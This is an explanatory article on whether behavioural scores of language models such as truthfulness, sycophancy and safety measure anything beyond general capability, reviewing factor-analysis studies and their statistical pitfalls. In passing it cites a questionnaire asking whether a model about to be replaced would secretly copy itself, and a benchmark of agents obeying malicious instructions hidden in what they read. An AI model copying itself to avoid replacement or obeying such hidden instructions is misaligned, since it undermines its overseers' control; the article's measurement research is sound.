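# Are the measured behavioural dimensions of language models distinct from general capability?

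## What would it mean for a behaviour to be distinct from capability?

A large language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text and responds to text with text. Researchers compare these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Many benchmarks cover skills such as mathematics, programming or general knowledge. Others cover behaviour, such as how often a model states falsehoods, how readily it drops a correct answer when the user objects (sycophancy), which requests it refuses, and whether its answers favour one social group over another. Researchers often publish the behavioural results as a profile, with separate scores for honesty, sycophancy and so on. Readers will naturally assume that each score describes a different aspect of the model.

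The scores in a behavioural profile may not measure separate traits. Stronger models do better on many tests, so a behavioural score could rise from one model to the next simply because the newer model is better at nearly everything. In the extreme case, every score in the profile would measure only general capability, with random error added.

To test whether a behaviour is distinct from capability, researchers start with a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per test. The example below uses invented scores from 0 to 100. "Truthfulness" is the share of questions that a model answers without repeating a common misconception, and "steadfastness" is the share of its correct answers that it keeps after a user wrongly objects.

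| Model | Mathematics | Knowledge | Truthfulness | Steadfastness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 35 | 70 |
| B | 35 | 40 | 40 | 45 |
| C | 50 | 55 | 60 | 80 |
| D | 65 | 60 | 65 | 50 |
| E | 80 | 75 | 75 | 65 |

Truthfulness scores rise with scores on the two capability tests, while steadfastness scores do not. This difference does not yet show that steadfastness is a real trait or that truthfulness is actually a skill.

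### Capability and disposition

Capability is how well a model can do tasks when it is trying to do them. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) says that a model has a capability if it would usually succeed if it tried, unfavourable conditions aside. A disposition is what a model tends to do when it is able to do more than one thing. Much of the literature calls this a "propensity", and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) uses the term to include biases, stylistic preferences, personality-like traits and value alignment.

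A single score can easily mix the two. Suppose a benchmark contains requests for help with a weapon and counts how often a model supplies working instructions. A weak model supplies none because it knows too little chemistry. A strong model may know the chemistry and decline. Both get a perfect safety score. The rate of harmful acts is a product:

rate of harm = (how often the model attempts the act) × (how often an attempt succeeds)

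A model that attempts 80% of harmful requests and succeeds in 5% of its attempts does harm in 4% of cases, as does a model that attempts 5% and succeeds in 80% of its attempts. If later training raises both success rates to 100% and attempt rates stay the same, harm rises to 80% for the first model and 5% for the second. This difference could not have been predicted from the original harm rates, which were identical.

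The same mixing occurs with honesty. A model may give a false answer because it tends to agree with the user or because it does not know the correct one. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues list this among the faults of existing tests, which conflate propensity with capability whenever their situations vary in difficulty. They therefore wrote deliberately easy multiple-choice items, so that lack of skill would seldom explain a wrong choice.

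### Correlations, components and residuals

A correlation is a number from −1 to +1 that measures how closely two columns of scores follow a straight line. At +1 all the points lie on a rising line, at −1 they all lie on a falling line, and near 0 there is no straight-line trend. In the invented matrix, mathematics correlates with truthfulness at 0.98 and with steadfastness at −0.05. A rank correlation, usually Spearman's, first replaces each score with the model's rank, which gives 1.00 for truthfulness and −0.10 for steadfastness. Ranks are often safer because nobody knows whether the step from 20 to 35 on a mathematics test is as large as the step from 65 to 80.

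A residual is a score minus its predicted value. The line that best predicts truthfulness from mathematics rises by 0.7 points for every point of mathematics. Model C's predicted truthfulness is 55, but it scored 60, so its residual is +5, the largest for truthfulness. The line that predicts steadfastness from mathematics is nearly flat, and the residuals range from −17.5 for model B to +18 for model C. The square of the correlation is the share of the variance in scores (their average squared distance from the mean) that the line accounts for. That share is about 96% for truthfulness and less than 1% for steadfastness.

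With more than two columns, it helps to compress them into principal components. A principal component is a weighted sum of the test scores, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. Once the four invented columns are on a common scale, the first component weights mathematics, knowledge and truthfulness about equally, nearly ignores steadfastness, and captures about 74% of the variance. The second component is almost steadfastness alone and captures about 25%. Researchers use this technique to build a capability index, which summarises many capability benchmarks in one number per model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) applied it to 26 chat models and twelve such benchmarks, and found that the first component held 70.8% of the variance. The paper used each model's position on that component as its capability score, then computed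 the rank correlation between that score and a range of safety benchmarks. Choosing how many components to keep is a separate problem. One common method is parallel analysis, which discards any component no larger than those in random data of the same size.

A component only summarises test scores, whereas a latent factor is an unobserved quantity that a researcher assumes causes the scores on several tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) gives the basic model as x = Lf + e, where x is the list of one language model's test scores, f is the list of its values on the latent factors, L is a table of loadings, and e is the error. A loading is how strongly a test's scores depend on a factor.

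### The sceptical hypothesis

The sceptic about behavioural profiles holds that one factor is enough. For model *i* and test *j*:

sᵢⱼ = λⱼ cᵢ + eᵢⱼ

A model's score s on a test equals the test's loading λ times the model's capability c, plus noise e. The only difference that matters between honesty tests and algebra tests is their loadings.

This claim can be tested. If all scores are on a common scale and the noise in each test is independent of capability and of the noise in every other test, the correlation between tests *j* and *k* must equal the product of their loadings, λⱼλₖ. For example, a test with a loading of 0.9 should correlate at 0.72 with a test whose loading is 0.8, and at 0.27 with one whose loading is 0.3. Loadings can be negative, so the hypothesis allows for a behaviour that gets worse as models improve. It also allows for a behavioural test that barely correlates with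 capability, since on this view a test with a loading near zero is nearly all noise. A weak correlation with capability therefore does not refute the sceptic, although people often treat it as if it did.

The residuals are a better place to look. Once one subtracts λⱼcᵢ from every score, the sceptic expects the remainder to be patternless. A model with a high residual on one sycophancy test should be no more likely than any other model to have a high residual on a second sycophancy test, or on a fresh set of questions for the same test. (The usual statistic for two tests is the partial correlation, which removes a third measure from both before correlating them.)

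Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that is not measurement noise. One way to estimate it is to score the models on two halves of a test and see whether the results agree. If model C again scores near 80 on new steadfastness questions and model B near 45, the steadfastness column in the invented table measures something stable. If the models' order reshuffles, the column was noise, and its independence from mathematics is not evidence that steadfastness is distinct from capability. Low reliability also pulls correlations towards zero, so a noisy test of capability can appear to measure something else. For example, a test that measures only capability, but with a reliability of 0.49, will correlate with true capability at only 0.70, the square root of 0.49.

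Even a stable residual may not reflect a disposition. Kearns separates measurement error, which comes from passing circumstances, from item-specific error, which comes from the particular question, such as a confusing phrase. Item-specific error can be stable, because a model that misreads a phrase may misread it on every run. The stable part may also reflect a second skill. For example, models with equal average capability scores may differ in how well they handle long documents, which would affect their results on a behavioural test full of long documents. The formula also assumes that behaviour changes linearly with capability. If a behaviour first rises and then falls as models improve, its correlation with capability may be zero even though capability determines it completely.

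### Three claims in one word

Calling a behavioural measure "distinct" from capability can mean at least three things. The statistical claim is that scores vary between models in ways that capability does not predict. The measurement claim is that the test measures the property it is named after. The causal claim is that the behaviour can change while capability stays the same.

Height and weight show how the statistical claim can fail while the measurement and causal claims hold. Taller adults weigh more on average, but height and weight are different properties. A tape measure measures height and scales measure weight. A person can gain ten kilograms without growing taller, and people of the same height differ in weight in ways that persist from day to day. If diet and exercise in some country were so uniform that height predicted weight almost perfectly, the statistical claim would fail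 there. The other two would still hold, because scales would still measure people's weight and a change of diet would still make them heavier.

A high correlation between a behaviour and capability has more than one possible explanation. Ren and colleagues take it as a sign that a benchmark likely measures capabilities rather than a separate safety attribute. Another possibility is that the companies with the money to train the most capable models also spend the most on making them honest, so two separate properties rise together because no company improves only one. The correlation alone cannot show which explanation is right, but it does mean that someone who already knows those models' capability scores learns little about their ranking from the behavioural test.

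Researchers support the measurement claim by comparing tests. Convergent validity means that different tests of the same property agree. Discriminant validity means that tests of different properties agree less than tests of the same property do. In Kearns's example, two mathematics benchmarks that correlated no better with each other than with a geography quiz would provide no evidence of a specifically mathematical ability. Two honesty tests have to meet the same standard. The classic way to apply it is the multitrait-multimethod design, in which researchers measure each of several properties by several methods.

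Benchmark designers often leave this work undone. Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that roughly half tested abstract phenomena, such as "harmlessness", without a clear and uncontested definition, and that only half came with a justification that they measured what they should. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young raise a similar problem for questionnaires that describe a scenario and ask a model what it would do. In one of their examples, the prompt tells the model that it will be replaced tomorrow and asks whether it will secretly copy itself. A model at work inside a company's systems would have to infer this from emails, chat messages and files, and could then do many things besides answer yes or no. They concede that their evidence is preliminary and that the link between answers and conduct is an open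 empirical question. But the burden of proof is on whoever names the test. A stable score on such a questionnaire that was independent of capability would support the statistical claim, but it would not show that the score has anything to do with conduct.

Psychologists call it the jangle fallacy to assume that two measures are different because they have different names. *Welcome to the jangle (fallacy)* (Terry, Lea and Field, 2026) examined the supposed difference between statistics anxiety and mathematics anxiety, which has decades of literature behind it. Two groups of British psychology students, 489 and 245 people, answered the standard questionnaire for each anxiety, together with rewritten versions in which the statistics items referred to mathematics and the mathematics items to statistics. The items did not group by subject, and students seldom reported one anxiety without the other.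 When some students took a statistics test and others a mathematics test, anxiety rose by similar amounts. The rewriting guarded against mistaking a difference in what the questionnaires covered for a difference between traits, which is also a risk with language-model benchmarks. Only one of the original questionnaires, for example, had a section on fear of asking for help.

Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) released rubrics and test items for 28 propensities in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*. The battery lists the need for achievement separately from achievement as a value, and does the same for power, because research on humans distinguishes the need from the value. They write that this distinction has yet to be shown in artificial systems. Their agreement check tested whether a second language model, using the rubrics, could recover each item's intended label. It did not estimate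 any system's propensities, so it is unknown how many distinct dimensions the 28 names represent.

Testing the causal claim requires an intervention. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues carried out a simple one on twelve models. They used system prompts, which are instructions that precede the user's question, to tell each model to show seven different levels of each of four tendencies: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and answering beyond one's knowledge. The correlation between the instructed and measured levels was 0.9 or higher in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and tendency, though for introversion only four of the twelve models reached 0.9. This is good evidence that the measured tendencies can be changed, but the causal claim also requires capability to stay the same under the same prompts. Capability may also affect how far a tendency moves. One model, Llama 3.2,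 stayed on the cautious side even when instructed to answer beyond its knowledge, and the researchers could not tell whether it resisted the instruction or was not capable enough to follow it.

### The model panel

Every correlation in this field depends on the model panel, the set of models used to compute it, and can differ between panels even if no individual model changes. Height and weight, for example, correlate very strongly in a group that runs from infants to adults, less strongly among adults, and hardly at all among boxers in one weight class, who weigh nearly the same whatever their height.

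In a small panel, removing one model can also change a correlation substantially. In the invented matrix, mathematics and steadfastness correlate at −0.05. Removing model A changes the correlation to +0.24, and removing model B instead changes it to −0.41. Real panels are larger, but often not as large as one would like. Ren and colleagues count MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, as a test of alignment with human preferences. They found that it correlated with capability at 0.787 among chat models and at 0.642 among base models, which have not had the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The gap may reflect that training, but with 26 chat models and 27 base models, it could equally be due to chance.

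A more basic problem is that such a panel may not represent any wider population. A psychologist who tests a sample of adults wants to generalise to adults, but Kearns doubts that language models form a population in this sense. Companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, the set of models changes far faster than any human population, and model size, a design choice with no human counterpart, affects almost every score. The chat models in Ren and colleagues' panel included one with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with well over a hundred billion. Even a modest dependence on capability will dominate a behavioural score over so wide a range. Someone choosing among the five strongest models on sale is in the position of the boxing trainer, and may learn very little from the wide panel's correlation about how those five differ.

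## How many dimensions do studies of model scores find?

One of the first studies to count the dimensions in language models' scores, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), found three. It used the results of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of benchmark results. Scores on most tasks correlated positively with each other, and the mean correlation was 0.56. The researchers then used factor analysis, which estimates latent factors from such correlations, along with how strongly each task is related to each factor. They chose the number of factors by the Hull method, which balances fit against the number of factors. They interpreted the three factors as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text) and reasoning, which accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance respectively.

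The solution fit the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on the comparative fit index, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually look for at least 0.9. Burnell and colleagues expected this with so few models, and a Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, produced much the same groups of tasks. The reasoning factor also depends on very few models. Two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 3.58 and 3.11 on it, the next model scored 1.04, and the other 26 scored between −0.60 and +0.61. The top two account for nearly four-fifths of the variance in these scores.

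Two common tests of behaviour, BBQ and TruthfulQA, had the highest loadings on the reasoning factor. BBQ checks whether a model falls back on social stereotypes, and TruthfulQA checks whether it repeats common misconceptions. BBQ correlated at 0.97 with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, which supports the view that behavioural scores reflect general capability. But two models far outscored the rest on both BBQ and GSM8K, and two such outliers can produce a correlation this high almost by themselves. They were also the largest models in the set known to have been trained both to follow instructions and to give answers that people liked. That training could have improved their mathematics and reduced their stereotyping separately.

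Other early analyses gave different counts. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, report that Ilić (2023) found a single factor that explained 85% of performance on two public leaderboards. They themselves analysed 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, one of them TruthfulQA. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance and was roughly an average of all eight tests. The second emphasised mathematics and programming, the third mainly programming, and the three together explained about 97%.

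These counts conflict less than they seem to. Burnell and colleagues rotated their factors, redistributing the shared variance so that each task would load mainly on one factor. The rotated factors still correlated with one another, comprehension and reasoning at 0.51. The 27 HELM tasks have a mean correlation of 0.56, so their first principal component must hold at least 58% of the variance, which means that these scores also contain one dominant dimension. Ruan and colleagues kept three components because three were enough to reconstruct nearly all the scores. Reconstructing the scores is a reasonable aim, but it does not require the second and third components to be larger than chance would produce.

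### Parallel analysis

Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965, compares the variance each component explains with the variance expected by chance. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) applied it to 19 models' scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science.

1. Put all columns of the score matrix on a common scale, compute the correlations between them and extract the principal components. Each component has an eigenvalue, which is the amount of variance it captures when every test contributes one unit. With five tests the eigenvalues add up to 5. Krakauer's first was 4.50, or 90% of the total, and his second was 0.35.
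2. Shuffle each column separately. Every test keeps the same set of scores, but they now belong to random models, so any remaining correlation between tests is luck.
3. Extract the components of the shuffled matrix. The largest eigenvalue will be above 1, because in a small matrix some tests always correlate by accident.
4. Repeat this many times (Krakauer did so 10,000 times). For the first eigenvalue, the second and so on, record the value that only 5% of the shuffled matrices exceed. In this case the thresholds were 2.06 for the first and 1.48 for the second.
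5. Starting from the first component, keep each one whose real eigenvalue is above its threshold, and stop at the first failure. Since 4.50 is above 2.06 and 0.35 is below 1.48, Krakauer kept one component.

The method helps avoid counting too many dimensions. An older rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1. In another of Krakauer's analyses, with nine models and six benchmarks, the second component had an eigenvalue of 1.49, so the older rule would have kept it. The threshold from shuffled data was 1.92, which excludes it.

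Parallel analysis can also count too few components. The first component accounts for 4.50 of the five units, which leaves only 0.50 for the other four together, so the second could not have reached 1.48 whatever the pattern in the remaining scores. The same arithmetic rules out a second component in six of Krakauer's seven analyses. His results are good evidence that a general component exists among these models, but they provide almost no evidence about whether it is the only one.

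### Larger matrices

More tests leave room for more components, and more models lower the thresholds. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, taken from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. It used principal axis factoring, which resembles principal component analysis but excludes variance unique to a single test. Parallel analysis indicated one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. This is much firmer evidence for a general factor than a panel of 19 models can give. However, a common factor is to be expected, because the researchers chose benchmarks that the field already treats as standard measures of intelligence and practical ability.

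*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) used the widest set of tasks and found a higher count, with up to three components above the threshold. Its dataset, WILD, covers 65 models and 163 tasks. The researchers ran every model on every task with the same software, so no scores are missing and all the models were tested the same way. The first component held almost 70% of the variance. If each task contributes one unit of variance, the other components share about 49 of the 163 units.

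Krumdick and colleagues also tested whether extra dimensions help predict new scores. They gave each test model a small number of questions, estimated its abilities from the answers, and predicted its results on tasks it had not yet taken. With 16 questions, a statistical model with a single ability did about as well as one with three. With 128 questions, the three-ability model had the smaller error on every task. Part of this gap may be due to the different rules used to choose questions for the two statistical models, but the result suggests that the extra dimensions are more than noise. The main analysis excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

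Krakauer suspects that a second dimension would appear in reasoning models, because they gain most on hard mathematics and science. In his data, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven from the following six months. He attributes the fall to companies beginning to specialise, but with so few models, one or two unusual ones could have caused it.

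Krakauer's check on release dates is more informative. Newer models tend to be better at everything, which alone makes tests correlate. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in each of the five benchmarks. After Krakauer subtracted that trend, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and the component still passed parallel analysis. So progress over time makes the general component look stronger but doesn't fully account for it.

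Krakauer also removed the first component and correlated the residuals. Seven of the ten pairs of tests correlated negatively, with a mean of −0.24 across all pairs, and he concludes that models gain some skills at the expense of others. But removing the first component produces this result even without such a trade-off. That component weights the five tests almost equally, so each model's five residuals must add up to nearly zero, and a model that scores above its prediction on one test must score below it on others. If the five tests have similar residual variance, the mean correlation between their residuals must be about −1/4.

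### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks pair by pair and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (Epoch's description of its method swaps these last two figures and counts 15 benchmarks.) Models' ranking on one benchmark therefore predicts their ranking on a benchmark from another category nearly as well as on one from the same category. The figures are rough because some pairs of benchmarks have only a few models in common. Epoch also warns that benchmarks covering many years of model releases will correlate highly, because models released far apart in time rank similarly on almost any test.

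Because of this agreement, Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into one number per model. Few models have been tested on all of them, so Epoch uses the models tested on more than one to work out how difficult each benchmark is relative to the others. A model then scores higher if it does well on harder benchmarks. This lets Epoch compare old and new models even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

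The index assumes a single dimension, so it cannot show that there is only one. Its high correlation with its component benchmarks is expected and does not show this either. Another version gives each model four ability scores. Most models have scores on only a few of the benchmarks, however, and many different sets of four axes fit such sparse data equally well. Repeated fits agree only after researchers add assumptions, such as that a new release in a product line is probably better than the previous one. The four axes are therefore not an estimate of the number of dimensions, which is what parallel analysis provides.

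Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* attempts to count the dimensions in the data behind the index. The table lists its result with those of other studies, including an analysis by Ilić and Gignac (2024) that Krakauer summarises.

| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Share of first component or factor | Dimensions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | Factor analysis, Hull method | 33% after rotation | 3 |
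| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 benchmarks | Factor analysis with four groups of tests set in advance | about 66% | 1 general factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 benchmarks | Principal components, share of variance | nearly 80% | 3 |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | Principal components, parallel analysis | 90%, or 77% without the time trend | 1 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | Principal axis factoring, parallel analysis | 75% | 1 |
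| Krumdick and colleagues | 65 | 163 tasks | Principal components, parallel analysis | almost 70% | up to 3 |
| Epoch AI | those with 8 or more scores | benchmarks from 2023 or later | Principal components, parallel analysis | about 50% | 1, with a second borderline |

The percentages depend on how many tests each study included, how similar the tests were and how widely the models differed in strength, so they cannot be used to rank the studies by how general their models' abilities are. The number of dimensions found depends on the same things and on the rule for deciding when to stop adding dimensions. Every study found one large shared dimension, but the studies differ on whether a few smaller ones should be counted.

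### "Claudiness"

For the analysis in the last row, Epoch AI used only benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. When a model had results at several reasoning settings, Epoch merged them and kept the best. Epoch then transformed the scores to stretch the ends of the scale, so that a step from 95% to 98% counts for more than a step from 50% to 53%, and filled in each of the many missing scores with a weighted average from the five most similar models.

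The first component explained about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even. Among the twelve benchmarks that mattered most, they ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The second component was borderline in the parallel analysis, and the rest looked like noise.

The second component had positive weights on tests of multi-step tasks, such as doing office work, operating a computer or playing the factory-building game Factorio. It had negative weights on two tests of visual understanding and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The analyst first described it as being good at multi-step tasks, bad at vision and perhaps bad at mathematics. A colleague who saw the list said "it's Claude", meaning Anthropic's family of models. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude,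 from two releases of Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Claude Opus 4. The five with the lowest values were all from OpenAI: GPT-5, o4-mini, GPT-4o-mini and two releases of GPT-4o. GPT-5 is far more capable than GPT-4o-mini, but both can have low values because the component is uncorrelated with general capability.

Epoch's method of estimating missing scores may have strengthened this pattern. If the models most similar to one version of Claude are other versions of Claude, its estimated scores will be close to theirs, and the family will look more uniform than it did on the tests themselves. Epoch argues that the component fits Anthropic's known priorities and probably results from deliberate choices. That is plausible, but Epoch interpreted the component after finding it, and the explanation would be more convincing if someone had predicted the component in advance.

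Claudiness is a profile of skills, so it does not show that models differ in disposition, but it illustrates how a behavioural score could be misread. Suppose Anthropic's models refused more requests than OpenAI's at every level of capability. Refusal would then correlate with the second component and hardly at all with the first. Someone who compared refusal only with the general capability score would conclude that it was an independent trait, when the data could equally reflect any other difference between the two companies.

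### One ability or many

Epoch describes two possible reasons why one dimension accounts for so much of the variance. In what it calls the "deep" case, a single ability underlies performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only improve a model by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" case, there are many separate abilities, and each takes its own work to improve. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers do all of that work at once and the scores rise together.

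The two cases produce nearly the same score matrix. Psychologists have had a similar argument about human intelligence for more than a century. As Krakauer recounts, Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people's scores on different mental tests correlate, and proposed that a general intelligence causes this. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that the correlations could arise because different tests draw on overlapping sets of smaller processes. Krakauer adds that language models' scores could also correlate because the models share much of their training text. A large first component is compatible with all of these explanations.

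History supports both of Epoch's cases. The program AlphaGo played the board game go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models, trained on broad collections of web text, beat specialised programs at many language tasks that nobody had trained them for individually. Epoch treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent case, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and multi-step tasks and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It regards developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence. Even that is inconclusive, because the specialised data might improve performance on everything.

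Epoch proposes testing models on unusual tasks that they cannot have practised and checking whether the scores still follow general capability, as they should if one ability underlies them all. However, outsiders do not know what a model saw in training, so they cannot say what is unusual for it. Selection is also a problem, because new benchmarks attract attention when the best models do badly on them.

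Haznitrama and colleagues ran something close to this test on a small scale. They adapted three human neuropsychology tests, which involve abstract patterns, tracking objects hidden in boxes, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the combined score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks, as we would expect if they all measured a single ability. But the picture version of the pattern test correlated with that average at only 0.09. This could indicate a separate visual skill, although with only ten models, a true correlation of 0.6 is also plausible.

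Training copies of one model on a single skill each, then measuring all the other skills, would be a more direct test than any comparison between models. Scores should rise on every skill if a single ability underlies them, and mostly on the trained skill if the abilities are separate. Burnell and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions scored higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50), which is hard to reconcile with a single ability that can only rise or fall as a whole. But their models differed in many other ways, so the training may not have been the cause.

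How to interpret a behavioural test that loads heavily on the first component depends on why the scores correlate. If they reflect one underlying ability, the loading suggests that the behaviour is largely a by-product of competence. If they rise together only because developers improve many things at once, a behaviour such as honesty may just be one of those things.

### Behavioural scores

The studies in the table used mainly capability tests. A factor analysis can only find dimensions on which its tests differ, as Burnell and colleagues acknowledge, so ten tests of knowledge and problem-solving could not reveal a dimension of sycophancy even if models varied in it enormously. Ruan and colleagues' main analysis also used only base models, before the training in which developers try to shape most of the behaviours that appear in a profile. (They found a similar structure in a separate set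 of models that had received such training, but again on capability benchmarks.)

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran a principal component analysis on a matrix made up largely of safety scores. Their audit covered benchmarks for agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. One benchmark tests whether a model recognises unsafe conduct in records of an agent's actions, another tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and a third measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. With 18 models and five variables, parallel analysis retained no factors. The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22. Wang and colleagues consider the panel too small to support a latent structure and make no claim about one.

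The result cannot count as evidence that no dimensions exist, as the thresholds in Krakauer's analysis show. His matrix had almost the same shape, with 19 models and five tests, and its first eigenvalue had to exceed 2.06. If five tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the first eigenvalue is 1 + 4*r*. At *r* = 0.22 that is 1.88, which is below the threshold. An analysis with this threshold would therefore miss a modest general factor running through all five variables.

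A disposition that only some of the tests measure is harder still to detect. If two of the five tests measured it and correlated perfectly, while the other three were unrelated to them and to each other, the first eigenvalue would be exactly 2 and parallel analysis would still discard the dimension. If three tests measured it and each pair correlated at *r*, the eigenvalue would be 1 + 2*r*, so *r* would have to exceed about 0.53 for parallel analysis to keep the dimension. Few behavioural benchmarks are likely to correlate that strongly when each has its own format and scoring rule. A fair search for behavioural dimensions would need at least three tests of each disposition and far more than 18 models.

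## How can one capability gradient look like several dimensions?

An analysis of test scores can produce several dimensions even when the scores depend only on capability. One reason is that scores cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so they do not rise in a straight line as models improve.

Suppose five models with capabilities of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 take an easy test and a hard test. There is no noise, and each score depends only on capability *c*, through an S-shaped (logistic) curve:

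score = 1 / (1 + e^(d − c))

A test's difficulty, *d*, is the capability at which a model gets half the answers right. It is −2 for the easy test and +2 for the hard one.

| Capability | Easy test | Hard test | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Both tests rank the models identically, but their scores are spaced differently. The step from the weakest model to the next adds 23 points on the easy test and 3 on the hard one. The step from the fourth model to the strongest adds 3 points on the easy test and 23 on the hard one. The correlation between the tests is therefore 0.79 rather than 1.

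When two tests correlate at *r*, the first principal component is the sum of their scores (on a common scale) and accounts for (1 + *r*)/2 of the variance, here 89.5%. The second is their difference and accounts for the other 10.5%. These two tests have the same spread, so the second component is the last column of the table. As capability increases, this difference rises and then falls by the same amounts, so its linear correlation with capability is zero. Yet capability determines it completely. For example, every model with a capability of 0 has a difference of 0.76. Someone who looked only at the correlation would report a new dimension unrelated to capability.

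A partial correlation makes the mistake worse. Each test correlates with capability at 0.945, so a linear model with a single factor predicts a correlation of 0.945², or 0.89, between the tests. The actual correlation is lower, and controlling for capability leaves a partial correlation of −0.98. The bend in the curves alone produces this apparent, almost perfect trade-off between two skills.

Parallel analysis does not prevent this error, because it removes only components that chance could produce. If a thousand models spread evenly over the five levels of capability took ten easy tests and ten hard ones of this kind, the second eigenvalue would be about 2.1. Shuffled data would seldom produce an eigenvalue above 1.3, so parallel analysis would keep the false dimension.

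### Difficulty factors

Psychologists ran into this problem when they applied factor analysis to single pass/fail questions. Suppose 90% of people pass an easy question, 10% pass a hard one, and everyone who passes the hard question also passes the easy one. A single ability explains these answers perfectly, but the correlation between the two questions is only 0.11. Questions of similar difficulty correlate more strongly, so factor analysis tends to separate easy questions from hard ones, producing groups that psychologists call difficulty factors.

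McDonald (1967) proposed fixing this in *Nonlinear Factor Analysis* by letting the relation between an ability and a score be a curve. His method starts like ordinary factor analysis, then fits whichever straight or curved model suits the data best. In the simplest curved case, an apparent second factor is a function of the first.

In the worked example, replacing each score *p* with ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) reverses the logistic curve. The easy scores become 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the hard scores become −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0. The tests now correlate at 1, the difference between them is 4 for every model, and the second component disappears. For real tests, the correction must also account for lucky guesses and for how steeply each score rises with ability. Item response theory, the branch of psychometrics that models the chance of a correct answer as a curve, accounts for both. Researchers should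 fit such curves before they count dimensions. Rank correlations also solve this two-test example, but they help less when many models are near the floor or ceiling, because their order then depends on noise.

The same thing could happen with behavioural tests. One sycophancy test might use crude pressure and another subtle arguments. Even if resistance to both depended only on capability, the tests could appear to measure different traits, because weak models would differ from one another mainly on the first test and strong models mainly on the second.

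### Model size as an ability

Capability depends heavily on model size, and Kearns argues that earlier factor analyses mistook size for an ability. For example, the comprehension factor that Burnell and colleagues found correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count. The models in their study ranged from 410 million to 530 billion parameters.

Kearns proposes a "structured capabilities model" that combines curved scores with an explicit role for size. The data are the scores of 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult puzzles about matters such as dates, sarcasm and logic. They come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models on the website Hugging Face. The method has three parts:

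1. It replaces each score *B* with ln[(*B* − *g*)/(1 − *B*)], apart from constants that set the scale. Here *g* is the score that random guessing would give. This straightens the curve.
2. It treats each ability as partly a result of size: ability = *w* × ln(number of parameters) + remainder. The weight *w* is how fast the ability grows with size, and the remainder is how far a model exceeds or falls short of what is typical for its size.
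3. It treats each straightened score as a weighted sum of the abilities plus an error specific to that subtask.

Ordinary factor analysis has only the third part. The observational scaling laws of Ruan and colleagues treat principal components as abilities, and principal components have no separate term for errors specific to one subtask.

When the scores were not straightened and size was left out, one factor accounted for 72% of the explained variance. In the full model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a proxy for size. However, the thesis also reports a version that straightened the scores but left out size, and its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. Straightening the scores therefore produced the change, and adding size made almost no difference. As in Burnell and colleagues' analysis, the factors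 were allowed to correlate, so a more even split does not rule out a strong general dimension.

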